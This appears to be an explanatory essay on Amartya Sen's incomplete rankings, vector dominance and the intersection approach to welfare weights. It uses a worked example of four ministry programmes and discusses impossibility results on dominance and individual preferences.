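# Dominance rankings and incomplete orderings as alternatives to a single welfare score

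## What is an incomplete ranking, and why prefer one to a single score?

An incomplete ranking is an ordering of options that may leave some pairs unranked. It is an alternative to evaluating human lives and public policies with a welfare score, a single number that combines health, education and other dimensions by fixed weights or a fixed formula. The most familiar example of a welfare score is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one figure per country. A welfare score ranks every pair of options, because any two numbers can be compared. An incomplete ranking places one option above another only where there is sufficient reason to. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has defended such rankings since 1970, first in the theory of collective choice and later in his work on poverty, living standards and justice. The main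 worry about them is the practical one that someone who has to choose may get no answer.

### Functionings, capabilities and four programmes

Sen (1985) begins his case in *The Standard of Living* with what should be measured. He compares two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is still more undernourished, because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that this person does not have the higher standard of living. He judges the standard of living by the life a person leads, which he describes in terms of functionings (what a person is or does, such as being healthy or being able to read) and capabilities (the person's real opportunities to achieve functionings).

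A capability is a real opportunity, so a legal right alone is not enough. In the 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), Ingrid Robeyns and Morten Byskov describe a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and the citizen has no transport. A neighbour with a car who stays at home on election day has the capability but not the functioning of voting. Some opportunities also can't be combined. A poor single parent may be able to take a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but not both. The capability set records that conflict because it contains all the combinations of functionings open to a person, whereas a list of separate opportunities would miss it.

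An evaluator who follows Sen this far has several dimensions to consider. Suppose a ministry can fund one of four programmes, and its staff have scored each on health, education and political participation, with higher numbers better. To get a welfare score, they multiply each number by a positive weight and add up the results, with the weights summing to 100 per cent. The last three columns give the totals under three weightings, with the weights in the order health, education, participation.

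| Programme | Health | Education | Participation | 50/30/20 | 30/50/20 | 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

A, B and C each come first once. The gap between the scores of A and B is twice the difference between the weights on health and education, so their order depends only on which of those two weights is larger. A ministry that changes its weights from 41/39/20 to 39/41/20 reverses its decision, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would justify the first set of weights over the second.

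A and B each beat D on all three dimensions, so they rank above D under any choice of weights. This is an example of vector dominance, in which one option is at least as good as another in every dimension and better in at least one. Sen calls the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering", and points out that economists already use the same reasoning in the Pareto principle, which ranks one state of society above another if someone has more utility in it and nobody has less. Critics of that principle, including Sen, had disputed whether utilities are the right things to compare, but not the step from "more of something and less of nothing" to "better".

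Vector dominance ranks only two of the six pairs formed by the four programmes, A over D and B over D. C has the lowest health and education scores but by far the highest participation score, so dominance cannot rank it against any of the others. Sen expects dominance to leave out some comparisons people want to make, and says that reasoning about relative importance has to supplement it.

### Unranked is not the same as equally good

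The definitions all use one relation, "at least as good as". A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. It is complete if, in every pair, at least one option is at least as good as the other. An incomplete ordering is transitive but not complete. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, x is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are unranked. Many philosophers say "incomparable" or "incommensurable" instead of "unranked", though usage varies.

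Two options can be unranked without being equally good, though in ordinary speech "neither is better" tends to be taken to mean "they are about equal". A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. Raising programme A's health score by a tenth of a point gives A+ at (7.1, 5, 4), which is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, by transitivity. But A+ still scores two points lower than B on education, so vector dominance leaves A+ and B unranked. A and B are therefore not equally good in this ranking. Under a score with equal weights, A and B do tie, at 5.33, and the extra tenth of a point makes A+ better than B.

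Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, trace a version about preferences to a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. In the standard example, from Joseph Raz in 1986, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. It still does not seem better, so the original two were not equal.

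The result for the four programmes follows from the definition of vector dominance, but the result for the careers depends on a judgement that critics dispute. One career may be better without the person knowing which. Or "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, and the two careers may be a borderline case; Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), contends that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being "on a par". The disagreement makes some practical difference, because the person should find out more if the explanation is ignorance, but further facts may not help if it is vagueness or parity. On any of these views, a person who has to choose today cannot identify one career as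 better.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, makes a stronger claim, that good reasoning can end with a pair left unranked. He imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody. The other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen says Ashraf may think the matter through and still neither rank one outcome above the other nor judge them equally bad. (If they were equally bad, one more victim would make the second attack worse.) Ashraf can still be quite sure that losing Nineveh is less terrible than losing the whole of Syria. The example fails for the many readers who will think a thousand lives obviously outweigh a city, but it does illustrate Sen's position that every question of the form "is x at least as good as y?" has a definite answer, and that for some pairs the answer is no in both directions.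 He distinguishes this from a tentative gap that more information or thought might close. He also warns against blaming the lack of a common unit, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them.

### The case for one number

Economists have long found a single measure attractive. Sen begins his account with William Petty, who estimated national income in the 1670s and promised to express himself "in Terms of Number, Weight, or Measure". A century later the chemist Antoine Lavoisier hoped that good national accounts would leave no "differences of opinion" in political economy. Those differences remain, but a single score has practical advantages. A ministry that has adopted 50/30/20 can compare every pair of programmes, including pairs nobody had thought of when it fixed the weights. Anyone with the table can check its arithmetic. They can also see that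 one point of health counts for as much as two and a half points of participation, and a citizen who finds that outrageous knows what to object to. With ten thousand possible programmes instead of four, a planner can have a computer search for the highest total.

Sen describes the conflict as one between relevance and usability. To be relevant, a measure has to reflect the complexity of a life, and to be usable, it has to be one that people can apply. He grants that both matter.

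The objection is that nobody has shown where the one correct set of weights would come from. The weights could be based on people's satisfactions or desires, so that health counts for as much as people want it, but Sen replies that people in lasting deprivation learn to want little. Someone poor, overworked and ill may report contentment, and weights based on contentment would then count this adjustment to hardship as success. A vote or public discussion among the people affected could give a set of weights democratic authority, but it would not show that the minority had reasoned badly, and the next vote might go the other way.

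The formula, like the weights, presents a difficulty. Robeyns and Byskov observe that some capabilities are worth very little without others. A person with no food, for example, benefits little from a library. A weighted sum ignores this. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, goes further and rejects trade-offs among the ten central capabilities on her list. In her view, the state owes every citizen a minimum level of each, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

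Hedden and Nebel (2024) treat the problem as analogous to voting, with each dimension as a voter. In the ministry's table, health ranks the programmes A, B, D, C. Education ranks them B, A, D, C, and participation puts C first, then A and B level, then D. Vector dominance corresponds to a rule under which one programme beats another only if no voter ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. This explains why the rule settles so few comparisons, and why going beyond it is contentious, since any further verdict overrules at least one voter. Real electorates also disagree about weights. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) have in mind climate policy and pandemic response, where people differ over how much inequality should count, and they suggest that a partial ordering can still yield practical solutions.

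Sen regards it as begging the question to argue that a complete ranking must exist because decisions need one. He is right that the usefulness of a complete ranking is no evidence that good reasons support one. But it does not follow that all weightings are equally defensible; one that put 98 per cent on participation would need a very unusual argument. Sen's own approach keeps a set of admissible weights, those that people accept as reasonable, and ranks a pair when all of them give the same order. His point also does not show that a ministry does better without a score. A rough number that everyone can inspect may do less damage than an official's unexplained discretion, and much depends on whether an incomplete ranking can guide action at all.

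### What it takes to act decisively

"Decisive" can mean several things here, and an agent (whether a person, a ministry or an AI system) may be decisive in one sense but not in another.

The least demanding test is whether the agent can always pick something. Under vector dominance, none of the four programmes is optimal, meaning at least as good as all the others, so an agent that insists on an optimal programme will choose none of them. But A, B and C are undominated, meaning no available programme ranks above them, and Sen considers it reasonable to choose any of the three. In *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, Bellanca and Biggeri (2013) object that this gives too little attention to the choices people care about most. They borrow a case from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli, in which a mother of equally talented twins can pay for only one of them to study music. She could toss a coin,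 but she finds the idea repugnant because she wants a reason she can endorse.

That is why a ranking should be judged by what it excludes as well as what it selects. It should rule out enough options, for good reasons, to give the agent some guidance. Bellanca and Biggeri quote Sen as saying that rejecting the dominated options can substantially simplify a problem even when an incomplete ordering does not resolve it. In the ministry's case, this removes only D and leaves three programmes. A welfare score excludes far more, but not necessarily for good reasons. Under 50/30/20 weights, the ministry drops C, and if no one can say why participation should get 20 per cent rather than 50, it has dropped C without a good reason.

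The test of sequence is that choices made over time should not defeat one another. Suppose the ministry is running A+. It switches to B, which is permissible because A+ and B are unranked. A year later it switches from B to A, which is permissible because B and A are also unranked. The ministry now has a programme that its own ranking places below the one it started with, although the ranking allowed both switches. A fixed score prevents this, because each new programme would need a score at least as high as that of the one it replaced.

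A sceptic may suspect that an agent who does well on all these tests is secretly using a score. An official might claim to have only an incomplete ranking but fund A over B whenever the two compete, and C over A. Weights of 25/15/60 fit both decisions, and an observer could use them to predict the next one. This is weaker evidence of a hidden score than it seems, because many other weightings fit as well, and so might a habit that has nothing to do with welfare. If she chose B over A+ in one year and A over B in another, she could not be using any fixed score that gives health positive weight. But those are the same two choices that took the ministry from A+ down to A. If she avoids them by settling into a stable pattern, she will look from outside much like someone maximising a score. To tell the difference, the sceptic would have to know whether she keeps to earlier choices because she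 remembers them or because she has weights in mind.

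## How does Sen's intersection approach rank options without fixed weights?

Sen's intersection approach ranks one option above another only if all the admissible weightings put them in that order. A ministry's staff may be unable to agree on 50/30/20, or on any other weighting, but may still agree that some weightings are unreasonable. The approach excludes those and compares the options under the rest. Sen first developed the idea for a different problem, how to add up the welfare of different people.

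### From comparing people to comparing lives

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had considered only two extreme positions on whether different people's welfare can be compared. Some, such as Alfred Marshall, thought it was fully comparable, which allows economists to add up everyone's gains and losses. Others, such as Lionel Robbins, thought it could not be compared at all, which leaves only the Pareto principle for ranking social states. Sen pointed out that people often make judgements that fit neither position.

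In his best-known example, from his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) thinks we can accept without much difficulty that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. This does not require an exact exchange rate between Nero's welfare and anyone else's. Suppose that Nero gains 10 units on his own scale and that each of 1,000 other Romans loses 1 unit on theirs. If a unit of Nero's could be worth any multiple of a unit of theirs, we cannot tell whether the fire caused a net loss. But if it is worth at most 50 times as much as a unit of anyone else's, his gain is at most half of their loss, so the fire caused a net loss at every exchange rate within that limit.

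Sen called this partial comparability. The method gives the Pareto principle when the exchange rates have no limits, and the utilitarian sum, which ranks every pair of options, when each person has a single rate. The cases in between give incomplete orderings, some more complete than others, and Sen argues that fairly rough comparisons are often enough to settle a social decision. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, built a nested sequence of such orderings in which people have more say over a pair of options the more strongly they feel about it. He also worked out the smallest amount of interpersonal comparison needed to rank any given pair of social states.

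Sen introduced the concept of capability in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and by his 1985 lectures on the standard of living he was using ranges of weights for the dimensions of a life. The mathematics is much the same as in the Nero case, where the range reflects how roughly anyone can compare one person's welfare with another's. In the ministry's case, the range reflects disagreement or uncertainty about what matters in a life, which would remain even if everyone's welfare were fully known.

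In the 1985 lectures, Sen treats vector dominance as the starting point. Listing health, education and participation as valuable gives each a positive weight of unspecified size. He then suggests confining the weights to ranges, "possibly quite wide ranges", and notes that the ordering ranks more pairs as the ranges narrow. Bellanca and Biggeri quote an example he gave in 1992. Four people value a unit of x at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of y. They disagree about the number, but all four must prefer one unit of x and two of y to two units of x and one of y, a pair that vector dominance cannot rank.

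### The rule and its two limits

Write w for a weighting of the dimensions, with the weights adding up to 1, and W for the set of admissible weightings. The score of option x under w is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and so on for further dimensions. Then:

- x is at least as good as y if every w in W gives x a score at least as high as y's.
- x is better than y if, in addition, at least one w in W gives x a strictly higher score.
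- x and y are equally good if every w in W gives them the same score.
- x and y are unranked if some w in W puts x ahead and another puts y ahead.

The resulting ranking is transitive because the ranking under each weighting is transitive. If x ranks at least as high as y under every weighting, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z under every weighting. Requiring only a majority of weightings would not guarantee this. With three weightings, there can be a majority for x over y, another for y over z and a third for z over x, which is one reason to require unanimity.

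When W contains a single weighting, the rule ranks options by an ordinary welfare score. At the other extreme, W contains every weighting with no negative weights, including those that put all the weight on a single dimension, such as health or education. An option is at least as good as another under all of these weightings only if it is at least as good in every dimension, which is vector dominance.

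Programme A+ is programme A with slightly more health. A weighting that gives health zero weight scores the two the same, so not every weighting puts A+ ahead. The rule still ranks A+ above A because it requires a strict advantage under at least one weighting, not under all of them. A stricter rule that required an advantage under every weighting would leave the two unranked unless zero weights were excluded. Sen mentions the problem in a footnote about things that are valuable in some cases but possibly not in all, and says that the dominance condition would have to be adapted for them. He sees more trouble in a dimension that some people count as good and others as bad. Negative weights would then be admissible too, and having more of that dimension and no less of the others would no longer be enough to make an option better. Sen expects such cases to be rare among functionings, since things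 of mixed value are mostly means to something else.

Removing weightings from W can rank pairs that were previously unranked, but it can never reverse an existing ranking, because the remaining weightings already agreed on it. An existing ranking can change only by becoming a tie, which happens if all the remaining weightings score the two options equally. A ministry can therefore start with a very wide set, act on the rankings it produces, and narrow the set later without having to reverse any of them.

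### Why the corners are enough

Most admissible sets contain infinitely many weightings, but if scores are weighted sums and the limits on the weights form a polygon, it is enough to compare options at the corners. Any weighting in the polygon is a weighted average of the corners, and the gap between two options' scores at that weighting is the same average of their gaps at the corners. So if A is not behind C at any corner, it is not behind C anywhere in the polygon. If A is behind C at some corner, the approach cannot rank A above C, because that corner is itself an admissible weighting. Checking the corners also shows whether A is strictly ahead at some admissible weighting, since a gap of zero at every corner means a gap of zero everywhere.

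If three people favour weights of 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60, any pair of options they all rank the same way keeps that order under every compromise in the triangle between their positions. Adding those compromises therefore leaves the intersection ranking unchanged.

The argument works only if scores are linear in the weights. They need not be linear in health or education, so the ministry could count the first points of health for more than later ones, provided it fixed that curve beforehand. For larger problems, a computer can check for dominance. Jiménez-Martín, Mateos and Fernández del Pozo (2016), in *Dominance Measuring Methods for the Selection of Cleaning Services*, look for the admissible values at which one option does worst against a rival. If the option scores at least as high as the rival even there, and higher at some admissible values, it dominates. Finding the worst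 case is a linear programming problem when only the weights are uncertain, and can become quadratic when the value curves are uncertain too.

### What the ministry can settle

Suppose the ministry's staff agree that no dimension should get less than 20 per cent of the weight. The admissible weights then form a triangle whose corners are the first three rows below. If the staff later agree to cap participation at 40 per cent, the 20/20/60 corner is replaced by two new ones, shown in the last two rows.

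| Health/education/participation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/20/20 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 20/60/20 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 20/20/60 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 40/20/40 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 20/40/40 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The first agreement, on minimum weights, adds no rankings to those from vector dominance. A and B still beat D, and C remains unranked against all the others because it wins easily with weights of 20/20/60 and does badly with 60/20/20. A, B and C are still undominated.

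The second agreement has a much larger effect. A and B now both beat C at all four remaining corners, although A's margin is only 0.2 at 20/40/40. The ministry has ranked four of the six pairs and excluded C along with D. A and B remain unranked against each other, as do C and D.

The ranking does not depend on setting participation's maximum at exactly 40 per cent. With the 20 per cent minimums in place, A stays at least level with C throughout the set as long as that maximum is no higher than about 43 per cent, and B does so up to about 46 per cent. Staff who disagree over whether the maximum should be 35 or 42 per cent would get the same ranking either way, at least for these four programmes. Blackorby asked how little comparison between people is enough to rank a pair, and the same question applies here to dimensions.

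Limiting the weight on participation cannot rank A against B, since they have the same participation score. A judgement that health deserves at least as much weight as education would rank them. Punkka (2012), in *Rank-based information in multiattribute decision and efficiency analysis*, notes that groups who dispute numerical weights may still agree on an order of importance. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues describe a case of this, in which managers at a European underground railway had to choose a cleaning contractor. The managers found it hard to give numerical weights and said they would be more comfortable putting the criteria in order.

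If the ministry's staff accept that judgement about health, and also raise participation's minimum from 20 to 26 per cent, all six pairs are ranked, in the order A, B, C, D. The weights can still vary widely, with health between 30 and 54 per cent, education between 20 and 37, and participation between 26 and 40. This fits Sen's finding, reported by Bellanca and Biggeri, that an ordering usually becomes complete well before the weights become unique. But the ordering is complete only for these four programmes. A fifth programme with scores of 4, 5 and 7 would be unranked against A, because their order depends on whether health or participation has the larger weight, and the set of weights allows either.

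The percentages also mean nothing without the scales. Punkka explains that a weight reflects the value of moving between two stated levels of achievement, so no one can say how important health is without specifying how much health. If the staff scored health out of 100 instead of 10, a weight of 20 per cent would represent a different trade-off. The staff set a minimum of 20 per cent for each dimension and a maximum of 40 per cent for participation. These limits are harder to accept without thinking when they are restated as a trade-off, in which one point of participation is worth between a third of a point and two points of health.

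Decision analysts use nearly the same mathematics as Sen but often interpret the range of weights differently. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues describe imprecise weights as incomplete information about a decision-maker's preferences. The simulations they review test methods by how often each picks the best option in a "TRUE ranking", which assumes that a complete ranking exists but the analyst doesn't know it. On that assumption, it makes sense to estimate the order of A and B when the weights leave it undecided. Sen allows that A and B may have no order to estimate.

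### Any incomplete ordering as a set of scores

The orderings so far were derived from weights. Economists have also asked whether a person who starts with an incomplete ordering can be described as if they were using a set of scores.

An incomplete ordering can be represented by a set of scores, and in the most general case the proof is short. Let each option z define a score that gives an option 1 if it is at least as good as z and 0 if it is not. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every score that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1, so no score ranks y above x. If x is not at least as good as y, the score defined by y gives y a 1 and x a 0. The original ordering therefore contains exactly the comparisons on which all the scores agree. Theorists call such a set of scores a multi-utility representation.

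Scores made of ones and zeros have little practical use, so researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee better-behaved scores. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found such conditions in 2004 for choices between lotteries. Their main condition, independence, requires that if one lottery is at least as good as another, the ranking still holds when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Together with a continuity condition, this guarantees a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. This is standard expected utility theory without completeness, and with many utility functions instead of one. In 2011, Özgür Evren and Ok studied when a set of continuous functions can represent an ordering in settings without lotteries.

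These theorems bear on the sceptic who suspects an agent of secretly using a score. An official with an incomplete ordering behaves as though a committee of scores had to be unanimous, but it does not follow that she has any scores in mind, any more than a thrown ball has to solve equations. Nor can an observer read off one particular committee from her ordering, since different sets can represent the same one, just as the three panel members and the full triangle do. (An ensemble of reward models, the learned scoring functions used in training AI systems, has the same form if one output counts as better only when all the models agree.)

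Miyagishima and Yoshida apply the intersection approach to social welfare. They rank lists of utilities, one for each person, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. Their axioms are continuity, the Pareto principle, a transfer principle and separability. The transfer principle says that moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person does not make things worse if the total stays the same and the recipient does not end up better off than the giver. Separability says that people whose utility is the same in both states do not affect the comparison. Any incomplete ordering that satisfies these axioms corresponds to a set of evaluation functions. Each function converts every person's utility into a social value and adds up the results, with an extra unit of utility counting for less, or at least no more, the better off the person is. One state is at least as good as another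 if every function gives it at least as high a total.

Suppose two people have utilities of 4 and 4 in state X, 1 and 9 in state Y, and 2 and 5 in state Z. A plain sum puts Y above X, by 10 to 8. A sum of logarithms, which gives much more weight to the worse-off person, puts X above Y. If both functions are in the set, X and Y are unranked. The Pareto principle can't rank X and Z, because one person is worse off in X and the other is worse off in Z. But every function of the permitted kind puts X at least level with Z, because X has both the higher total and the more equal division.

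The disagreement here is about the shape of a curve, whereas the ministry's was about the size of three weights, so the result extends Sen's method to a question he had left open. But the result covers only separable functions, whose rankings do not depend on how well off the people unaffected by a policy are. No function in the set can therefore express the common view that the case for helping a poor person depends on how far ahead everyone else is.

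### Who decides which weights are admissible?

This approach may seem only to replace one choice that needs justifying with another. A ministry that couldn't justify giving participation 20 per cent now has to justify a maximum of 40. That maximum matters because it excludes the 20/30/50 weighting, which put C first. A citizen who favours that weighting will see A ranked above C and may reasonably feel that the ministry has excluded her view by definition. Sen noted a related difficulty in his Nobel lecture. If comparisons between people are matters of opinion, someone has to combine the opinions, and "this looks like a social choice exercise on its own".

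Sen first distinguishes self-evaluation, which compares a person's life with others' by that person's own values, from standard-evaluation, which compares it by values widely shared in the society. In the 1985 lectures he declines to say which is better in general, because that depends on the purpose of the comparison. A study of poverty needs shared standards, and he cites Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, who used questionnaires to find out what people in Britain considered necessary. The answers were fairly uniform, and by that standard about a seventh of the population fell below the minimum. Sen adds that the researcher in such a study treats other people's opinions as facts to be discovered and need not add her own.

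According to Bellanca and Biggeri, Sen wants public discussion and democratic acceptance of the weights when a group has to act on them. He does not offer a formula for this. Robeyns and Byskov, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that the capability approach is generally understood as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being. The open question of weights is a good example of this flexibility.

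Public discussion can't settle by itself which weightings are admissible. It may end without agreement, and if every opinion counted as admissible, one participant who would put 98 per cent of the weight on participation could block the verdict that A is better than C. Somebody therefore has to judge which weightings have survived criticism rather than merely been repeated. People with little political voice are the most likely to be absent when that judgement is made, and they may well be the people who would give participation the most weight.

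Choosing a range of weights is still a smaller problem than choosing exact ones. Everyone whose own weights fall within the range can accept the ranking of A and C without giving up those weights, whereas using a fixed score would require all but a few of them to accept weights they think are wrong. A range that is too wide leaves some pairs unranked that good reasons could have ranked, while one that is too narrow produces rankings that reasonable people would reject. A ministry in doubt can choose the wider range and rank fewer pairs. Sen defends leaving pairs unranked by asking why anyone should reject being "vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

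The approach also shows what each ranking depends on. A citizen need only agree that the three dimensions are good things to accept that A is better than D. To accept that A is better than C, given the minimum weights, she must also agree that participation deserves no more than about 43 per cent of the weight. The citizen who favours 20/30/50 can therefore see that she has to contest only this limit, and that she agrees with the ministry about D.

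A person may also consider her standard of living higher than her neighbour's when the common standard puts it lower. Sen sees no paradox in this, since the two judgments are answers to different questions. The disagreement is easier to accept in a survey than when a ministry uses the common standard to decide what she gets and she would rather have had something else.

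## Is a person with more of everything always better off?

A citizen who objects to the common standard might still be expected to agree that a neighbour with better health and more education is better off than she is. Sen extends vector dominance to people in this way. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, quote his claim that someone with more of one significant functioning than another person, and at least as much of every other, has the more valuable combination of functionings. This claim seems safe because it doesn't depend on whether health matters more than education, but it conflicts with another idea many people accept, that a person's own priorities determine whether a change in her situation leaves her better off.

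### Rawls's indexing problem

The conflict came out of a debate about the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls compares people by their primary goods, which are things he thinks people need whatever their aims in life, such as liberties, income and positions of authority. His theory gives special importance to the worst-off group. To identify that group, and to tell whether a policy helps it, someone has to combine the goods into an index.

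Rawls thought weighting different goods was less difficult than it seems. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) sets out Rawls's reasons. Everyone has the same basic liberties, so nobody has to weigh them against income. People who are better off usually have more of each unequally distributed good, so dominance identifies them without weights. Only the worst-off group then needs weights, and Rawls proposed asking which combinations of goods a representative member would rationally prefer.

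The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that weighing several primary goods against each other is in principle as difficult as comparing different people's welfare. In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson presented the problem as a dilemma. Using the same weights for everyone in the index means judging people with unusual priorities by someone else's idea of a good life, which philosophers call perfectionism. But if the weights follow each person's preferences, the index seems to become a measure of welfare, which Rawls had wanted to avoid.

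Sen hoped that the intersection approach, which ranks combinations of goods only where all admissible weightings agree, would ease the problem, and in 1992 he wrote that it "can indeed take us quite a distance". The more people's rankings of the goods overlap, the more comparisons an agreed index can make. People who want more of every good will at least agree that a larger combination is better than a smaller one.

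### How two people can each be better off than the other

Suppose person 1 ranks her possible situations by 3h + e, where h is health and e is education, and person 2 ranks hers by h + 3e. The table gives each person's health and education in two situations and the total under her own formula.

| Situation | Person 1 (3h + e) | Person 2 (h + 3e) | Who has more of both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 5), total 20 | (4, 4), total 16 | Person 1 |
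| Second | (6, 2), total 20 | (7, 3), total 16 | Person 2 |

The totals show only how each person ranks her own situations, so person 1's 20 cannot be compared with person 2's 16. Dominance implies that person 1 is better off than person 2 in the first situation and worse off in the second. But each person is indifferent between the two situations, so moving from the first to the second makes neither better or worse off. Person 1 must then also be better off than person 2 in the second situation, where dominance implies the opposite.

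Four assumptions produce the contradiction:

- A person with more of every dimension is better off than a person with less, whoever they are.
- Each person's own priorities determine whether a change in her situation makes her better off, worse off or neither.
- At least two people have different priorities.
- "At least as well off as" is transitive, including when it compares different people.

The contradiction arises even without assuming completeness. Tungodden and Vallentyne allow for unranked pairs, both within one person's life and between people. An incomplete ordering can't avoid the contradiction by leaving difficult pairs unranked, because the first two assumptions require every comparison in the example.

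The contradiction doesn't depend on exact indifference. Suppose the second situation instead gives person 1 (6, 2.5) and person 2 (6.5, 3). Person 1 now prefers the second situation, by 20.5 to 20, and person 2 prefers the first, by 16 to 15.5. Person 2 still has more of both in the second. The comparisons therefore form a cycle: person 1 in the second situation is better off than person 1 in the first, who is better off than person 2 in the first, who is better off than person 2 in the second, who is better off than person 1 in the second.

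Choosing different admissible weights does not change the ranking, because a person with more of everything scores higher under all of them. Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that the intersection approach takes us "too great a distance".

They also explain why dominance between people might be wrong. Suppose one person has 100 oranges and one apple, and cares almost only about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost only about oranges. The first person has more of each fruit, but it is hard to believe she is better off. The example is less convincing for health, since a person who cares little about her illness is still ill. Anyone persuaded by that reply will keep dominance and question whether people's own priorities should determine who is better off.

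### How general is the conflict?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a conflict of this kind in 1979, and economists have since shown that weak assumptions are enough to produce one. In *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, Brun and Tungodden (2004) proved that Sen's intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, consider a principle for ranking distributions that ignores who holds what. It ranks one distribution at least as high as another if the combinations in the two can be paired so that each one in the first has at least as much of everything as its partner. Suppose distribution X gives person 1 (5, 5) and person 2 (6.5, 3), distribution Y gives them (6, 2.5) and (4, 4), and both people prefer Y. The principle still ranks X at least as high as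 Y, because (5, 5) exceeds (4, 4) and (6.5, 3) exceeds (6, 2.5). The weak Pareto principle, which favours any change that everyone prefers, ranks Y above X. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that if two people have different preferences, no transitive ranking, complete or incomplete, can satisfy both principles.

This conflict remains even when the distributions being compared have the same total resources. If persons 1 and 2 swap their combinations in X, both gain, but the swap makes no difference under a principle that doesn't depend on who holds what. Fleurbaey and Trannoy find a similar conflict between weak Pareto and a cautious principle in favour of transfers from people who have more to people who have less. Fixing total resources removes that conflict for two people, but not for three or more.

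In his own paper, Fleurbaey asks how much of the dominance principle can be kept. He considers a range of combinations in which each has slightly larger and slightly smaller neighbours. He proves that dominance can hold between people throughout that range, while the index respects their preferences, only if they all rank every pair in the range the same way. Sen had hoped to build on partial agreement, but this result requires full agreement. If preferences may vary freely, the range has to be what Fleurbaey calls thin, meaning that of any two combinations in it, one is larger than the other. The combinations with equal health and education, such as (4, 4) and (5, 5), form a thin range.

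A defender of Sen could reply that justice concerns capabilities, so we should compare sets of opportunities. Fleurbaey extends the theorem to this case. One set dominates another if, for every combination in the second, the first contains a larger one. The same contradiction follows. He grants that a badly composed set of opportunities may be less harmful than a badly composed combination, since it still leaves some choice. But he sees no reason to ignore people's priorities in determining which opportunities they get.

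The conflict also arises when standards differ for reasons other than individual preference. In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, Pattanaik and Xu (2007) prove that no ranking of living standards can satisfy weak dominance, transitivity and continuity while giving even minimal respect to differences between individuals' evaluations or communities' norms. Weak dominance means that a person who has more of some functionings than another person, and no less of any other, is at least as well off. Continuity means that if one situation is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in the functionings of either.

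In a more general paper, *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, Pattanaik and Xu (2008) show that a single decision-maker can face the same problem. In their example, from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a buyer always ranks a car higher if it has more comfort and more style. When the two conflict, he gives more weight to comfort if the cars are Mercedes and to style if they are Bentleys. If comfort takes the place of health, style the place of education and the two makes the place of the two people, the figures above make the buyer's rankings form the same cycle. A ministry's rankings would also form a cycle if it gave more weight to health in one region and to education in another, while holding that anyone with more of both is better off.

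### What a planner can give up

Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that applying either Pareto or the transfer principle first, and using the other only where the first doesn't rank two options, leads to cycles. A planner who serves people with different priorities has to weaken one of the assumptions.

The simplest option is to keep dominance and override preferences. Fleurbaey proves that if dominance applies to all combinations and the index is continuous, the index must ignore individual preferences entirely. Suppose the planner scores everyone by h + e and replaces distribution Y with X. Person 1's score rises from 8.5 to 10 and person 2's from 8 to 9.5, so the planner counts both as better off, even though both prefer what they had under Y.

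Dropping continuity helps only a little. The planner could then rank everyone by h + e and use people's own priorities only to break exact ties, such as the one between (6, 4) and (4, 6). But even the smallest difference in h + e would outweigh any difference in what people care about.

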